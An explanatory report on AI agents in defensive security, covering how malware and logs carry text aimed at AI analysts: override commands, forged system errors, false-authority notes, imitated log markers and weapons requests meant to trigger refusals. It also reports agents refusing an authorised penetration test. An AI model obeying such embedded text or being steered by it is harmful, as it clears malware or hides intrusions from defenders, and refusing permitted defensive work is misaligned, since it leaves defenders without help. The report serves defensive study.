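# AI agents in defensive security work: handling attack material without being steered by it

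## Why defensive security work puts attack material in front of AI agents

Defensive security is the work of finding, studying and stopping attacks on computer systems. Defenders now hand part of it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a shell for typing commands, a browser or a decompiler (which turns a compiled program back into roughly readable code). These agents have to read attack material, including exploit code (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), malware, attack logs, write-ups of past break-ins and the output of security tools. Attackers wrote much of this material, and some of it contains text meant to mislead the AI that reads it. Safeguards against misuse also sometimes block defenders' requests, because asking for an explanation of a piece of malware closely resembles a request from a criminal.

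Organisations use AI agents in defensive security mainly because there are too many alerts for people to investigate. Many organisations run or rent a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches networks and handles the alerts that detection software raises. Most of these alerts are not real threats. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes the usual result: analysts investigate only some of the alerts, grow tired, leave their jobs and overlook real incidents. Vendors now sell agents to work through the backlog. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported one such release in November 2026. But adoption is less widespread than the marketing suggests. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) cited research by the security company Flashpoint suggesting that only 25% of security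 teams had actively deployed AI.

### What the agents read, and who wrote it

Triage is a first sorting of samples or alerts into harmless, suspicious and malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype agent from 2025 that does this for software files. Conventional tools first identify the file type and structure. The system then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of the order in which parts of the program can run. The language model examines the important functions using decompilers and other tools, and adds a summary of each function to an evidence log. A separate tool checks the draft report against that log, and the agent issues a verdict.

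This is mostly static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) contrasts it with dynamic analysis, in which the analyst observes the program as it runs. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a service that offers a similar choice at upload. The language model can parse a file's text as background for a question, or the service can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what code or an agent can reach. The sandbox doesn't filter text, so whatever the program prints can still reach the model.

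When an AI agent analyzes malware or a phishing email, an attacker wrote nearly all of the text it reads. Text stored inside a program can survive decompilation, scripts may contain comments, and a phishing email is entirely prose. Attackers have already planted messages for AI analysts in real samples. Microsoft's engineers also note that malware classification has no automatic check on the final answer, only expert review, so a verdict that the malware's author has influenced can't be caught automatically.

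Log review usually starts from an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the agent receives one alert and searches a live SIEM (a security information and event management system, where an organisation collects its logs) for supporting evidence. The organisation's own software writes each line of a log, but outsiders supply some of the contents, such as the user name someone tried at a login page, the web address they requested, or the name of the file they uploaded. An attacker can therefore put text in the log without getting past the login page.

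Incident response begins once an attack looks real. The agent may now read everything above together with the organisation's own playbooks, which are written procedures for containing an attack, so one task mixes trusted and hostile documents. The agent may also be able to act, for instance by locking an account or disconnecting a machine from the network. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes a system that pairs agents with fixed playbooks and leaves high-impact actions to analysts. Practitioners disagree about how much to automate. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One analyst saw little harm in locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day, but another considered automated actions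 too risky.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Its scope is the list of systems the testers may touch. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent on such a network reads scan results, web pages, configuration files, error messages and anything else the machines return. Administrators, software vendors and ordinary users wrote some of this material, but an earlier intruder or a defender laying bait could also have written some.

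Agents also study attacks to recognise or reproduce them. In the Google system that Ramsey and Chakravarty describe, an agent writes detection rules from repositories of offensive tools, reports of test attacks, malware analyses and blogs. *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), practice hacking tasks in which the player must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent searches 1,298 published write-ups of human players' solutions for hints. The researchers gathered their material from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can share code and data.

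Strangers wrote these write-ups, presumably most of them with good intentions. CRAKEN's software checks whether a write-up is relevant, whether the hint drawn from it is faithful to the source, and whether the hint answers the query. These are sensible checks against a model making things up, but they are not aimed at planted text. A hint that faithfully repeats a planted line would pass the faithfulness check.

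### One stream of text

An AI agent that analyses malware receives the decompiled code in the same text as its instructions. The software around the language model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the result of each tool call so far into one long text. The model continues this text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. When the continuation contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result and feeds the longer text back to the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this merging of trusted instructions and outside data as a general feature of current agents.

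Many systems mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool. But the markers are tokens too, and a model's tendency to follow them comes from training. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to standard models' lack of a built-in, verifiable way to tell which text carries authority.

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a fragment of a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same solution for language models. A database processes commands and data differently,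 but inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there may be nothing to separate.

An embedded instruction is text placed inside material to steer the AI that reads it. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat an embedded instruction as if its user or operator had given it. The term dates from 2022, and early discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the system will later pick it up. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the text sits on a public page until a model retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for example by email. Security work is exposed to both, because a doctored write-up can stay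 on a public site for years and attackers send defenders phishing emails and malware.

Mistakes are more serious when a model has tools, because a model with a shell can do damage as well as write something wrong. David C compares such a model to a "confused deputy", the old name for a privileged program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them, and considers language models inherently confusable.

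### Discussing an attack and aiming one at the agent

Suppose a defender asks an agent to summarise a CTF write-up. The author explains how they found a password left in a web page's source code, and tells readers to open the page source and search for it. Further down, the write-up contains a request for any AI reading it to praise the author's cat in the summary.

The passage about the password discusses an attack and belongs in the summary, as does the advice to open the page source. That advice is phrased as an order, but the author meant it for people who want to repeat the exercise. The line about the cat mentions no attack and contains no alarming words, yet it is the only part of the page aimed at the agent. A good summary leaves out the praise but mentions that the page contains a line addressed to AI readers, which a defender may well find more interesting than the rest.

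So vocabulary and grammar are poor guides. It is better to check whom the text addresses and whether the user's task gives the agent any reason to act on it. The answer can change with context even when the wording doesn't. If a researcher quotes the line about the cat in an article on prompt injection, for instance, the line is an example under discussion.

Sometimes an agent should act on what it reads. CRAKEN retrieves write-ups to borrow their methods, and if the user had asked the agent to solve the exercise, it would have been right to open the page source. Other cases are harder. A write-up could recommend a step that damages the machine of anyone who follows it, without containing any text aimed at AI readers. A forged log entry could lead an agent to a false conclusion without instructing it to do anything. Xu and colleagues treat such false evidence as a separate weakness from embedded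 instructions, and it can fool human analysts too.

### Two opposite failures

An agent can obey instructions in the material it analyzes. In the cat example, the result is a silly summary. In malware triage, the agent could clear a malicious file, and in log review it could close an alert about a real intrusion. A penetration-testing agent could go outside its scope. Radey and colleagues examined the code of existing reverse-engineering agents and commonly found that the model could run any command it produced. They argue that someone could craft a program that tricks such an agent into running malicious code.

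The agent, or a safeguard around it, can also decline to handle the material. A refusal is a model's own decision, learned in training, not to help with a request. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers for misuse and can block them. Both can make mistakes because attackers and defenders want to know the same things about an exploit, and little in the request proves who is asking. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, two of the agent programs, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task although the university had authorised it. The researchers' own agent ran on the same underlying models and did not refuse, which they attribute to its prompts and surrounding software. A defender who meets a refusal can do the work by hand, but that takes time, which may matter a great deal during an attack. The defender can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters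 anyone can download and run on their own machines without a provider's classifier.

Obeying attack text and refusing to discuss it are separate failures because they come from different judgements, one about whose instructions count and one about which subjects are acceptable. An agent can make both mistakes at once, declining to explain the password trick and then praising the cat. It can also avoid both by discussing an attack in full for an authorised defender without following any instructions in the text. Some safeguards do roughly trade one failure for the other. A filter set to catch more hostile text, for example, will usually catch more ordinary security writing as well.

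### Layers of protection

Defenders and AI companies combine several safeguards:

- Trained behaviour: developers train the model to put its user's and operator's instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and to refuse some harmful requests.
- A safety classifier screens for misuse, so it protects the public from the person using the agent and does little to protect that person from the material.
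- An injection detector is a classifier that labels incoming text as containing prompt injection or not, and its usefulness depends heavily on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Quarantine is a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides or acts.
- A sandbox limits the damage if hostile code runs or the agent itself goes astray.
- Limits on tools, which ordinary software enforces, fix in advance which commands the agent may run and which systems it may touch.
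- Human review puts a person between the agent's output and its consequences.

David C would rely mainly on safeguards that contain no language model, because text that confuses a model does not affect a fixed rule in the same way. The same article repeats a principle from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this principle, an agent triaging malware would have no privileges, because the malware's author has none. An agent that only delivers a verdict can still do its job under that restriction. An incident-response agent has to read the attacker's files and also disconnect machines from the network, so its designers must either separate the reading from the acting or put a person between the two.

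That person has to keep checking the agent's work. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected that once the tool worked, someone would skip a check because it was easier, and skipping would gradually become routine. Review can also miss the effects of embedded instructions, because a busy reviewer tends to read the agent's account of the material instead of the material itself, and an embedded instruction may already have shaped that account.

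## Malware that carries messages for AI analysts

Malware authors have long tried to make their programs hard to study, such as by encrypting parts of the code or making the program quit when it detects an analyst's virtual machine. Since early 2025, some have also included sentences addressed to any AI model that reads the file. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice through 84 samples that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. These sentences have no effect when the malware runs, so they can help the attacker only if they reach a language model during triage.

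### From file to verdict

A triage pipeline typically starts with ordinary software, as in Microsoft's Project Ire, and this software extracts whatever a model could read. A script is already text, so the software can pass on the source code unchanged, including the comments (notes for human readers that the computer skips). For a compiled program, one tool collects the strings, which are runs of readable characters such as error messages and web addresses, and a decompiler reconstructs the code. When a file is too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the software has to select which parts to send, and some scanners send only the beginning.

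Next, the software assembles a prompt that begins with fixed instructions, such as a request to describe the file and judge whether it is malicious. The extracted text follows, usually between markers that show where the sample begins and ends. The software then converts the model's reply into a status that other systems can act on, for example by releasing a package to users, blocking it or sending it to an analyst.

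An agent repeats the middle of this process, requesting one function after another until it has seen enough. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a session in which OpenAI's o3 model used IDA, a program for disassembling compiled code, through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. Some of these setups also let the model run shell commands.

The malware author's words enter the prompt at the extraction step. The author also decides what comes first in the file, which may be the only part that reaches the model. An author who can guess the markers that show where the sample begins and ends can copy them into the sample, so that it seems to end early and the text that follows seems to come from the pipeline. An author who can't get a favourable verdict may still be able to prevent any verdict.

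### Skynet: a single command

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many security products. The program's author had named it Skynet. According to Check Point Research, it looked half-finished: it set up resources it never used, and it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. It also contained a short passage with instructions for an AI model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

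This is the simplest form of prompt injection, an open command that competes with the user's request. If it had worked, the pipeline would have received a false verdict in a reply that looked normal. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, first o3 and then GPT-4.1. Both ignored the command and continued the analysis.

Two models are a small sample, and the researchers thought the passage was badly written, so its failure is weak evidence of how better attempts would do. They could only guess why the malware's author had included it, but practical interest, curiosity and a personal statement all seemed possible.

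A test published a month later had the opposite result. Melo (2025), in *Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection*, describes a small calculator program that secretly opened a reverse shell whenever the user added two numbers, giving a remote attacker a command line on the user's machine. Google's command-line assistant gemini-cli spotted the reverse shell when the code had no embedded instruction, but missed it after Melo put one at the top. GitHub Copilot also missed it in a similar test. In another variant, gemini-cli told the user to approve a command so that it could analyse the project, but the command opened a reverse shell.

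Melo published this for Pangea, a security vendor, and wrote both the malware and the embedded text, so he could adjust the text until it worked. The tools were general coding assistants, not malware scanners, and the models behind them are now well over a year old. Still, the test shows that a model can find malicious code and then miss the same code when a few lines are added above it. The last variant is worse than a missed detection, because a user who trusted the assistant would have infected their own machine by asking whether the project was safe.

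Attackers have started adding these messages without waiting for evidence of this sort. The oldest family in Fetterman's collection, FRUITSHELL, is a reverse shell with a two-line comment in which the attacker tells AI readers that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. It contains no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. The trick is easy to copy, but its spread isn't evidence that it works, since an attacker loses almost nothing by adding two lines that fail.

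### macOS.Gaslight: a false record of failures

The text in Skynet was easy to recognise as a command. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate approach in a Mac program uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. The program lets its operator control a machine remotely and can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity.

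It also contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text in total. Some report expired access tokens, insufficient memory, a full disk or repeated operation failures. Others are false warnings about injection vulnerabilities and static analysis flags. The author surrounded the messages with formatting and markers like those a triage pipeline uses to separate its own instructions from the sample.

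This text can mislead an agent even if the agent follows only its real instructions. During a long task, the surrounding software regularly reports errors to the model, and giving up is a reasonable response to a full disk or an expired token. A model that mistakes the fake messages for reports about its own session may stop early, shorten the analysis or refuse to continue. Training a model to ignore commands in data would therefore only partly help. The messages are false evidence in Xu and colleagues' sense, but they concern the agent's working conditions rather than the attack under investigation.

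Ordinary software can check most of these claims. The program that runs the agent can detect a full disk or an expired token without relying on the model. If only that program could end a session for technical reasons, the 38 messages would be much less effective, although they could still lead the model to write a poor analysis by suggesting that time was short.

SentinelLABS worked out the purpose of the text by examining the file, and reports no test of the text against a model. It found that the static engines on VirusTotal still missed the program a month after the upload, but this isn't evidence that the text worked, because conventional engines of this sort don't take instructions from the text they scan. It is unknown whether the fake messages ever stopped a real analysis. The report does show that a capable attacker thought AI triage was common enough to prepare for and had some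 idea of how such pipelines format their prompts.

### Hades: provoking a refusal

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that spread through public code libraries. The worms steal programmers' credentials, and several versions have used those credentials to publish more infected packages. In June 2026 a wave named Hades reached the Python Package Index (PyPI), where Python programmers get most of their add-on code. On 8 June attackers published malicious versions of six bioinformatics packages in less than a minute, Raj (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*.

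The malicious JavaScript file in these packages was over five megabytes. Its first 99 lines were a comment presented as a classified briefing, which claimed to suspend the reader's safety rules and asked for detailed help with biological and nuclear weapons. All the working code was on line 101.

Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* concludes that the attackers wanted the model to refuse the weapons request. A scanner that sends the beginning of a file to a model would send that request first. The model's safety training, or a safety classifier in front of it, might then work as intended and end the defender's analysis before it reached line 101.

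Accounts of the comment differ. StepSecurity (2026), which examined the same version of one of the packages, describes instructions for the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean infrastructure and write a favourable report. That would be a longer version of the Skynet approach. Raj prints the opening lines, which contain a request for weapons instructions, and this strongly supports the refusal theory. The comment may have contained both kinds of text, or the attackers may have used more than one version.

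SentinelLABS also mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud source code carried a special string meant to make Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stop analysing it.

That source code appeared on GitHub on 12 May 2026. Datadog Security Labs (2026) reports that GitHub seems to have removed it soon afterwards, but several copies already existed. According to Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), the group behind the worm released the code deliberately, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so later attacks that resemble Shai-Hulud may come from other people.

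The refusal trick has since appeared in an unrelated attack. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, and the rest of the script downloaded more malware. In earlier attacks, the group had checked whether analysis tools such as IDA were running on the machine, so the comment fits its habit of preparing for defenders' tools.

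As with Gaslight, the purpose of these comments is much clearer than their effect. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that no public report names a model or product that the UAC-0099 script defeated. The reports on Hades don't name one either. Zscaler ThreatLabz lists a false clean verdict as "observed" in the Hades file, but it identifies no scanner that gave such a verdict. Its evidence is the embedded text and StepSecurity's description of it.

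There is no good evidence of failure either. Socket reports that its AI scanner found the malicious start-up code in a related package called langchain-core-mcp, but that package didn't include the JavaScript file with the weapons comment, so the detection didn't test the scanner against it. Endor Labs, which published Raj's report, had the six bioinformatics packages quarantined within 30 minutes but doesn't say whether a language model was involved. By then, stolen data had begun to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account, within about 20 minutes of the packages' publication, so even a short delay in triage can help an attacker.

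### How often such text works

The best published figure comes from Fetterman, who reported in October 2026 that the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That was more than a year after Check Point's two tests, so the problem has not gone away as models improved. The figure is an overall rate for those techniques, so it can't serve as a result for Gaslight, Hades or any other single sample.

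A 35% success rate is worthwhile for a malware author, since adding a comment takes almost no effort, especially if the author has dozens of packages in circulation. But the attack still fails in most runs, so a defender who repeats the analysis might catch what the first run missed. If runs were independent, the attack would succeed three times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). They are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same text is acting on the same model, so the real benefit of repeating the analysis would be smaller.

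### When the model returns no verdict

Skynet was meant to produce a false verdict. Gaslight and the Hades comment could succeed even if the analysis produced no verdict, provided the pipeline handled the missing verdict badly. Cruder methods can also prevent a verdict. ESET mentions a package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious script.

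The danger lies in the step that converts the model's reply into a status. A programmer might write that step to release the file unless the reply contains a finding of malware. If the model refuses, crashes, reaches its token limit or abandons the task, the reply contains no finding, so the step releases the file as though the model had examined it and found nothing.

To prevent this, Zscaler ThreatLabz says a scanner that refuses to analyse a file should escalate it and "never clear it". The file's status has to be "not analysed", and the same should apply if the scanner crashes or times out.

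A refusal can't count as a "harmless" verdict because it gives no information about the code. A model that refuses after reading the first 99 lines of the Hades file is responding to a request for weapons instructions, and it would also have refused if line 101 had contained a harmless calculator program. Attackers can also trigger refusals on purpose. If the scanner approved refused files, anyone could get malware past it by pasting in a comment, and this would work better the more reliably the model refused.

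Once the pipeline escalates refusals, the comment works against the attacker. A request for a nuclear weapon design seems out of place in a library for comparing genomes, so it draws attention to a file that might otherwise have passed as a routine update.

The same reasoning applies to files the model read only in part. If the software sent the first tenth of a file and the model found nothing wrong, the accurate record is that the first tenth looked harmless. A pipeline that doesn't store how much the model read can't distinguish that result from a harmless verdict on the whole file, and an attacker who knows this can put the malicious code further down.

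Escalation can add alerts for a team that already has more than it can read. Some harmless files will trigger refusals, and this is likely in bioinformatics, where a package for studying disease may well mention dangerous pathogens. ESET also warns that attackers could deliberately push AI agents towards steps that need human review, just to cause delay. To limit the extra work, the pipeline can send escalated files to a sandbox or a different model first, and pass only those that remain unclear to an analyst.

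Delay also matters less if nobody is waiting for the file. Zscaler ThreatLabz recommends a cooldown period during which an organisation's users can't install newly released packages. With a cooldown of a few days, an unanswered question about a package does very little harm, and the Hades packages, which were available for half an hour, would have been gone before any of those users could install them.

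### Checks that ignore the message

Embedded text can only steer a system that interprets it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) drew wide attention to the Hades comment by quoting Socket's assessment. In that assessment, Socket stresses that conventional methods still work on such files.

A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware, such as a sequence of bytes. The scanner only compares the file with the pattern and reports whether they match, so it cannot treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Code parsing breaks a script down into its grammatical structure to see which functions it calls and with what data. Comments are not normally part of that structure, so a parser effectively starts at line 101 of the Hades file. Entropy checks measure how random a stretch of data looks, because encrypted code looks more random than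 ordinary code. Behavioural checks are a form of dynamic analysis, usually done in a sandbox. The computer skips the comment, and the program then downloads its tools and searches for passwords as it would on a victim's machine.

Simple rules could flag several signs of Hades without reading any prose. Raj notes that the attackers uploaded the packages with a JavaScript program instead of the usual Python tools, and that the new versions had no matching changes in the projects' public source code. The Python packages also contained a very large JavaScript file.

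These methods are immune to the message, but they aren't enough on their own. Conventional engines missed Gaslight for at least a month. Apple's built-in protection did recognise it, but through a hash, a digital fingerprint that matches only one exact file, so changing a single character in the program would defeat the rule. Skynet looked for signs of a virtual machine before doing anything else, to hide its behaviour from sandboxes. Attackers have spent decades learning to get around conventional checks, which is largely why defenders wanted a model that could read unfamiliar code. It makes sense to run the model alongside conventional checks, and to ensure that a favourable result from the model can't overrule an alarm from a signature or a sandbox.

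The messages also give defenders something new to search for. Fetterman argues that text written for a model has to be in plain language and is therefore always detectable, and Talos looks for such text when it collects samples. Skynet's author, for example, encrypted most of the program's strings to hide them from analysts, but a message that a model is supposed to read can't be hidden that way. A search for one exact sentence would have found FRUITSHELL and all nine scripts that copied it.

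Another option is to remove the text before the model sees it. This is fairly easy for scripts, because a parser can delete every comment. Doing so would have removed the weapons request from the Hades file, but not the messages in Skynet or Gaslight, which are stored as data inside compiled programs, next to the web addresses and file names that an analyst needs. A pipeline that strips comments should also keep a copy of them, since a comment aimed at AI readers is useful evidence about who wrote it.

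### Do strong refusals create blind spots?

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, and others argue that strong refusals create blind spots for defenders. The Hades comment illustrates this. Developers train models to refuse requests about biological and nuclear weapons as reliably as possible, and an attacker can exploit that reliability. The attacker doesn't have to know which model the defender uses or how its prompt is worded, because nearly all commercial models refuse such requests. The weapons comment also doesn't have to override the user's instructions, as a command like the one in Skynet does. It only has to trigger a refusal that the developer deliberately trained into the model.

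Refusals also hinder defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use open-weight models with the refusals removed, while a defender who rents a commercial model usually can't change its safeguards. For this reason, Bianco (2026) argues in *Sorry, I can't help with that* that defenders need what he calls operational sovereignty, the ability to customise the guardrails on the AI they depend on, or they risk losing their advantage.

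Others place the fault in the pipeline. Socket describes the Hades comment as a trick against naive systems that pass the start of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted data. Zscaler ThreatLabz wants scanners built so that a package's contents can never enter the model's instructions, and SentinelLABS advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. On this view, a model refuses because the question was badly prepared. If the model were told that a suspicious file contains a request for weapons instructions and asked what the rest of the file does, it would have no reason to decline.

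This reply is convincing for embedded commands but less so for provoked refusals. Markers can identify the source of the text, but a safety classifier may react to the subject alone, so a request for weapons instructions may trigger it even inside the markers. Gaslight's imitation markers are also a problem for pipelines that rely on marking alone. Keeping hostile text away from the model would avoid both problems, but the pipeline would have to identify that text before the model has read it.

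The blind-spot argument also doesn't require models to become more willing to discuss weapons. People analysing the Hades file needed a model that would mention the question in the comment, leave it unanswered and go on to line 101. The damaging kind of refusal ends the whole task because of a single passage in the material. Developers could reduce it through training without giving anyone more information about weapons. A separate classifier is harder to change in this way if it can only allow or block an exchange.

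Bianco's proposal would let a security team relax any of those classifiers that kept interrupting malware analysis. But providers would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a criminal who passed that check could relax the classifiers too. A security team can isolate samples and escalate refusals without waiting for its model provider to make that decision.

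## Instructions hidden in security logs

An attacker who hides a message in malware has to wait for someone to scan the file. Getting a message into a security log is easier, because defenders set up their systems to record what outsiders send. For example, a web server usually records the requested address and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser. An attacker can replace that line with any sentence. If the request is also an attempted break-in, detection software may raise an alert that brings the sentence to the AI agent.

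Most research on indirect prompt injection concerns web pages and documents, where the attacker has to plant text and hope that a model retrieves it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) argues that logs are different because attackers can get text into them without extra effort, and defenders can't assume that the text is mostly harmless, since logs exist partly to record hostile activity. The embedded instruction also arrives in the same request as the attack, so a defender who discards the request to remove the instruction loses the evidence too.

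LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes an early demonstration, with log entries dated August 2025. A consultant at the security company embedded instructions in a web request, a failed remote login and a failed Windows login, then had a different language model summarise each log. All three summaries gave a false source address. The Windows summary also named a payroll computer as the origin, which could have sent an analyst to investigate the wrong machine. The original log entries still held the correct details. The consultant reported only successes, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such text works.

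### The log-injection experiment

Pandey and Bhujang measured this in May 2026. They assumed an attacker who had no login and could only send traffic to the defender's public services. This attacker knew that a language model would read the logs but didn't know its prompt. For each condition the researchers used 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, such as SQL injection or password guessing, and 80 recorded ordinary traffic. They then added text to one field of each malicious entry, using four classes of attack:

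- A direct override orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from someone in the security team who has already approved the entry.
- Imitated log structure copies the markers that end a log entry and adds a forged verdict, much as Gaslight imitated the format of a triage pipeline.
- An obfuscated instruction is made to look like encoded data.

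The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It had three tasks: classifying an entry, summarising it, or recommending a response (remediation).

The researchers also compared four ways of building the system. The undefended version joined the log fields together in the prompt. The second version, a structured prompt, put each field between tags and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a keyword filter that replaced likely embedded instructions before the model saw them. The fourth, constrained output, used the structured prompt without the filter and limited the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations. Combining the attacks, defences and tasks gave 48 conditions.

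Direct overrides never changed a classification from malicious to benign, even without defences. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to safety training, since the usual wording of such commands is well known. The obfuscated instructions failed on every task. False authority and imitated structure were much more effective, as these success rates show:

| Task and attack | Undefended | Structured prompt | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
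|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Remediation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Remediation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The undefended model labelled 68% of the 120 attacks benign (first row), or about 82. Structured prompts reduced this to 18, but under constrained output it was about 40.

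Constrained output, the best defence on average, reduced the mean success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% without defences to 11.8%. These averages include the two classes of attack that almost always failed. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

### Why restricting the output didn't solve the problem

Constrained output prevents the model from writing anything outside the permitted form, such as a link supplied by the attacker. But it doesn't control how the model chooses among the permitted answers. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the model reads the false claim of authority before it picks a label. The claim changes how the model weighs the evidence, and "benign" is still a permitted label.

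This explains why the attack still worked, but not why it worked more often than with structured prompts alone. The difference between 15% and 33% is probably real, since it exceeds the margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced binary choice leads to more "benign" decisions, but this is less convincing because the method, as they describe it, also allows the label "suspicious".

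Summarization was the most vulnerable task. A classifier only has to pick a label, while a model writing a summary also chooses which evidence to mention and how serious to make it sound. With imitated structure and no defences, 96% of summaries (about 115 of 120) left out the attack, played it down or reached a harmless conclusion. Constrained output reduced this to 38%. Failures remained because the model could still choose a reassuring template.

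A monitor that searches only for the word "benign" would miss most of these failures. A summary can describe a break-in attempt as routine traffic, or leave it out, without giving a verdict. Pandey and Bhujang scored explicit benign labels separately and found none in the undefended summaries spoiled by imitated structure. But the one spoiled summary they print calls the traffic benign, so the zero may partly reflect how they counted labels. A better monitor would compare the summary with the original alert and check that the summary still reports the attack.

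Attacks on remediation succeeded less often than attacks on summaries, but when they did succeed, the advice was to take no action against a real attack. An analyst might notice a vague summary but has less reason to look again after a clear recommendation to do nothing.

### How far the results apply

Pandey and Bhujang tested one model, which was already old and small in May 2026. The model had no tools, and the attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing its answers. Their logs were also artificial. With real logs, logging software may shorten or reformat a field before a model sees it, which could break an embedded instruction or help it work. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, tested which attacker-written fields survive in a production SIEM and can steer the agents that read it.

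The paper's simulation shows how quickly such findings can go out of date. A simple program that imitated the model, using success rates from earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious entries past the undefended classifier, but none got past the real one.

Direct commands still work on some models. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models that chose tools for managing a network. Without defences, obvious commands in tickets, alerts and logs led to an unsafe choice in 67.5% of cases, and fake approvals or other claims of authority did so in 97.5%. A prompt warning the models about untrusted text reduced these rates to 13.5% and 37.8%. False authority was harder to stop here too, but defenders still need to test for plain commands.

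The number of log entries also affects whether the attack works. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 tests in which five small open-weight models summarised logs, and the attack was meant to get the attacker's email address into the summary as a contact for the incident. It succeeded in 16.1% of all runs, but in 60.4% when there were only ten entries and one contained the embedded instruction. With 50 entries, it never succeeded, although the instruction reached the models every time. Pandey and Bhujang gave their model one entry at a time, so their 96% figure may overstate the risk for a summary of a whole day's traffic. It is more relevant to an agent investigating a single alert, because the agent narrows the log to a few suspicious entries.

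Larger models are not necessarily safe. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The attacks were meant to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's answer, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks that spread an instruction over several entries succeeded 76.4% of the time, and they can get past a filter that checks each entry separately. Input filtering, stronger prompts and output checks together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%, at which an attacker who can send thousands of requests could still succeed many times.

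### When the agent can change systems

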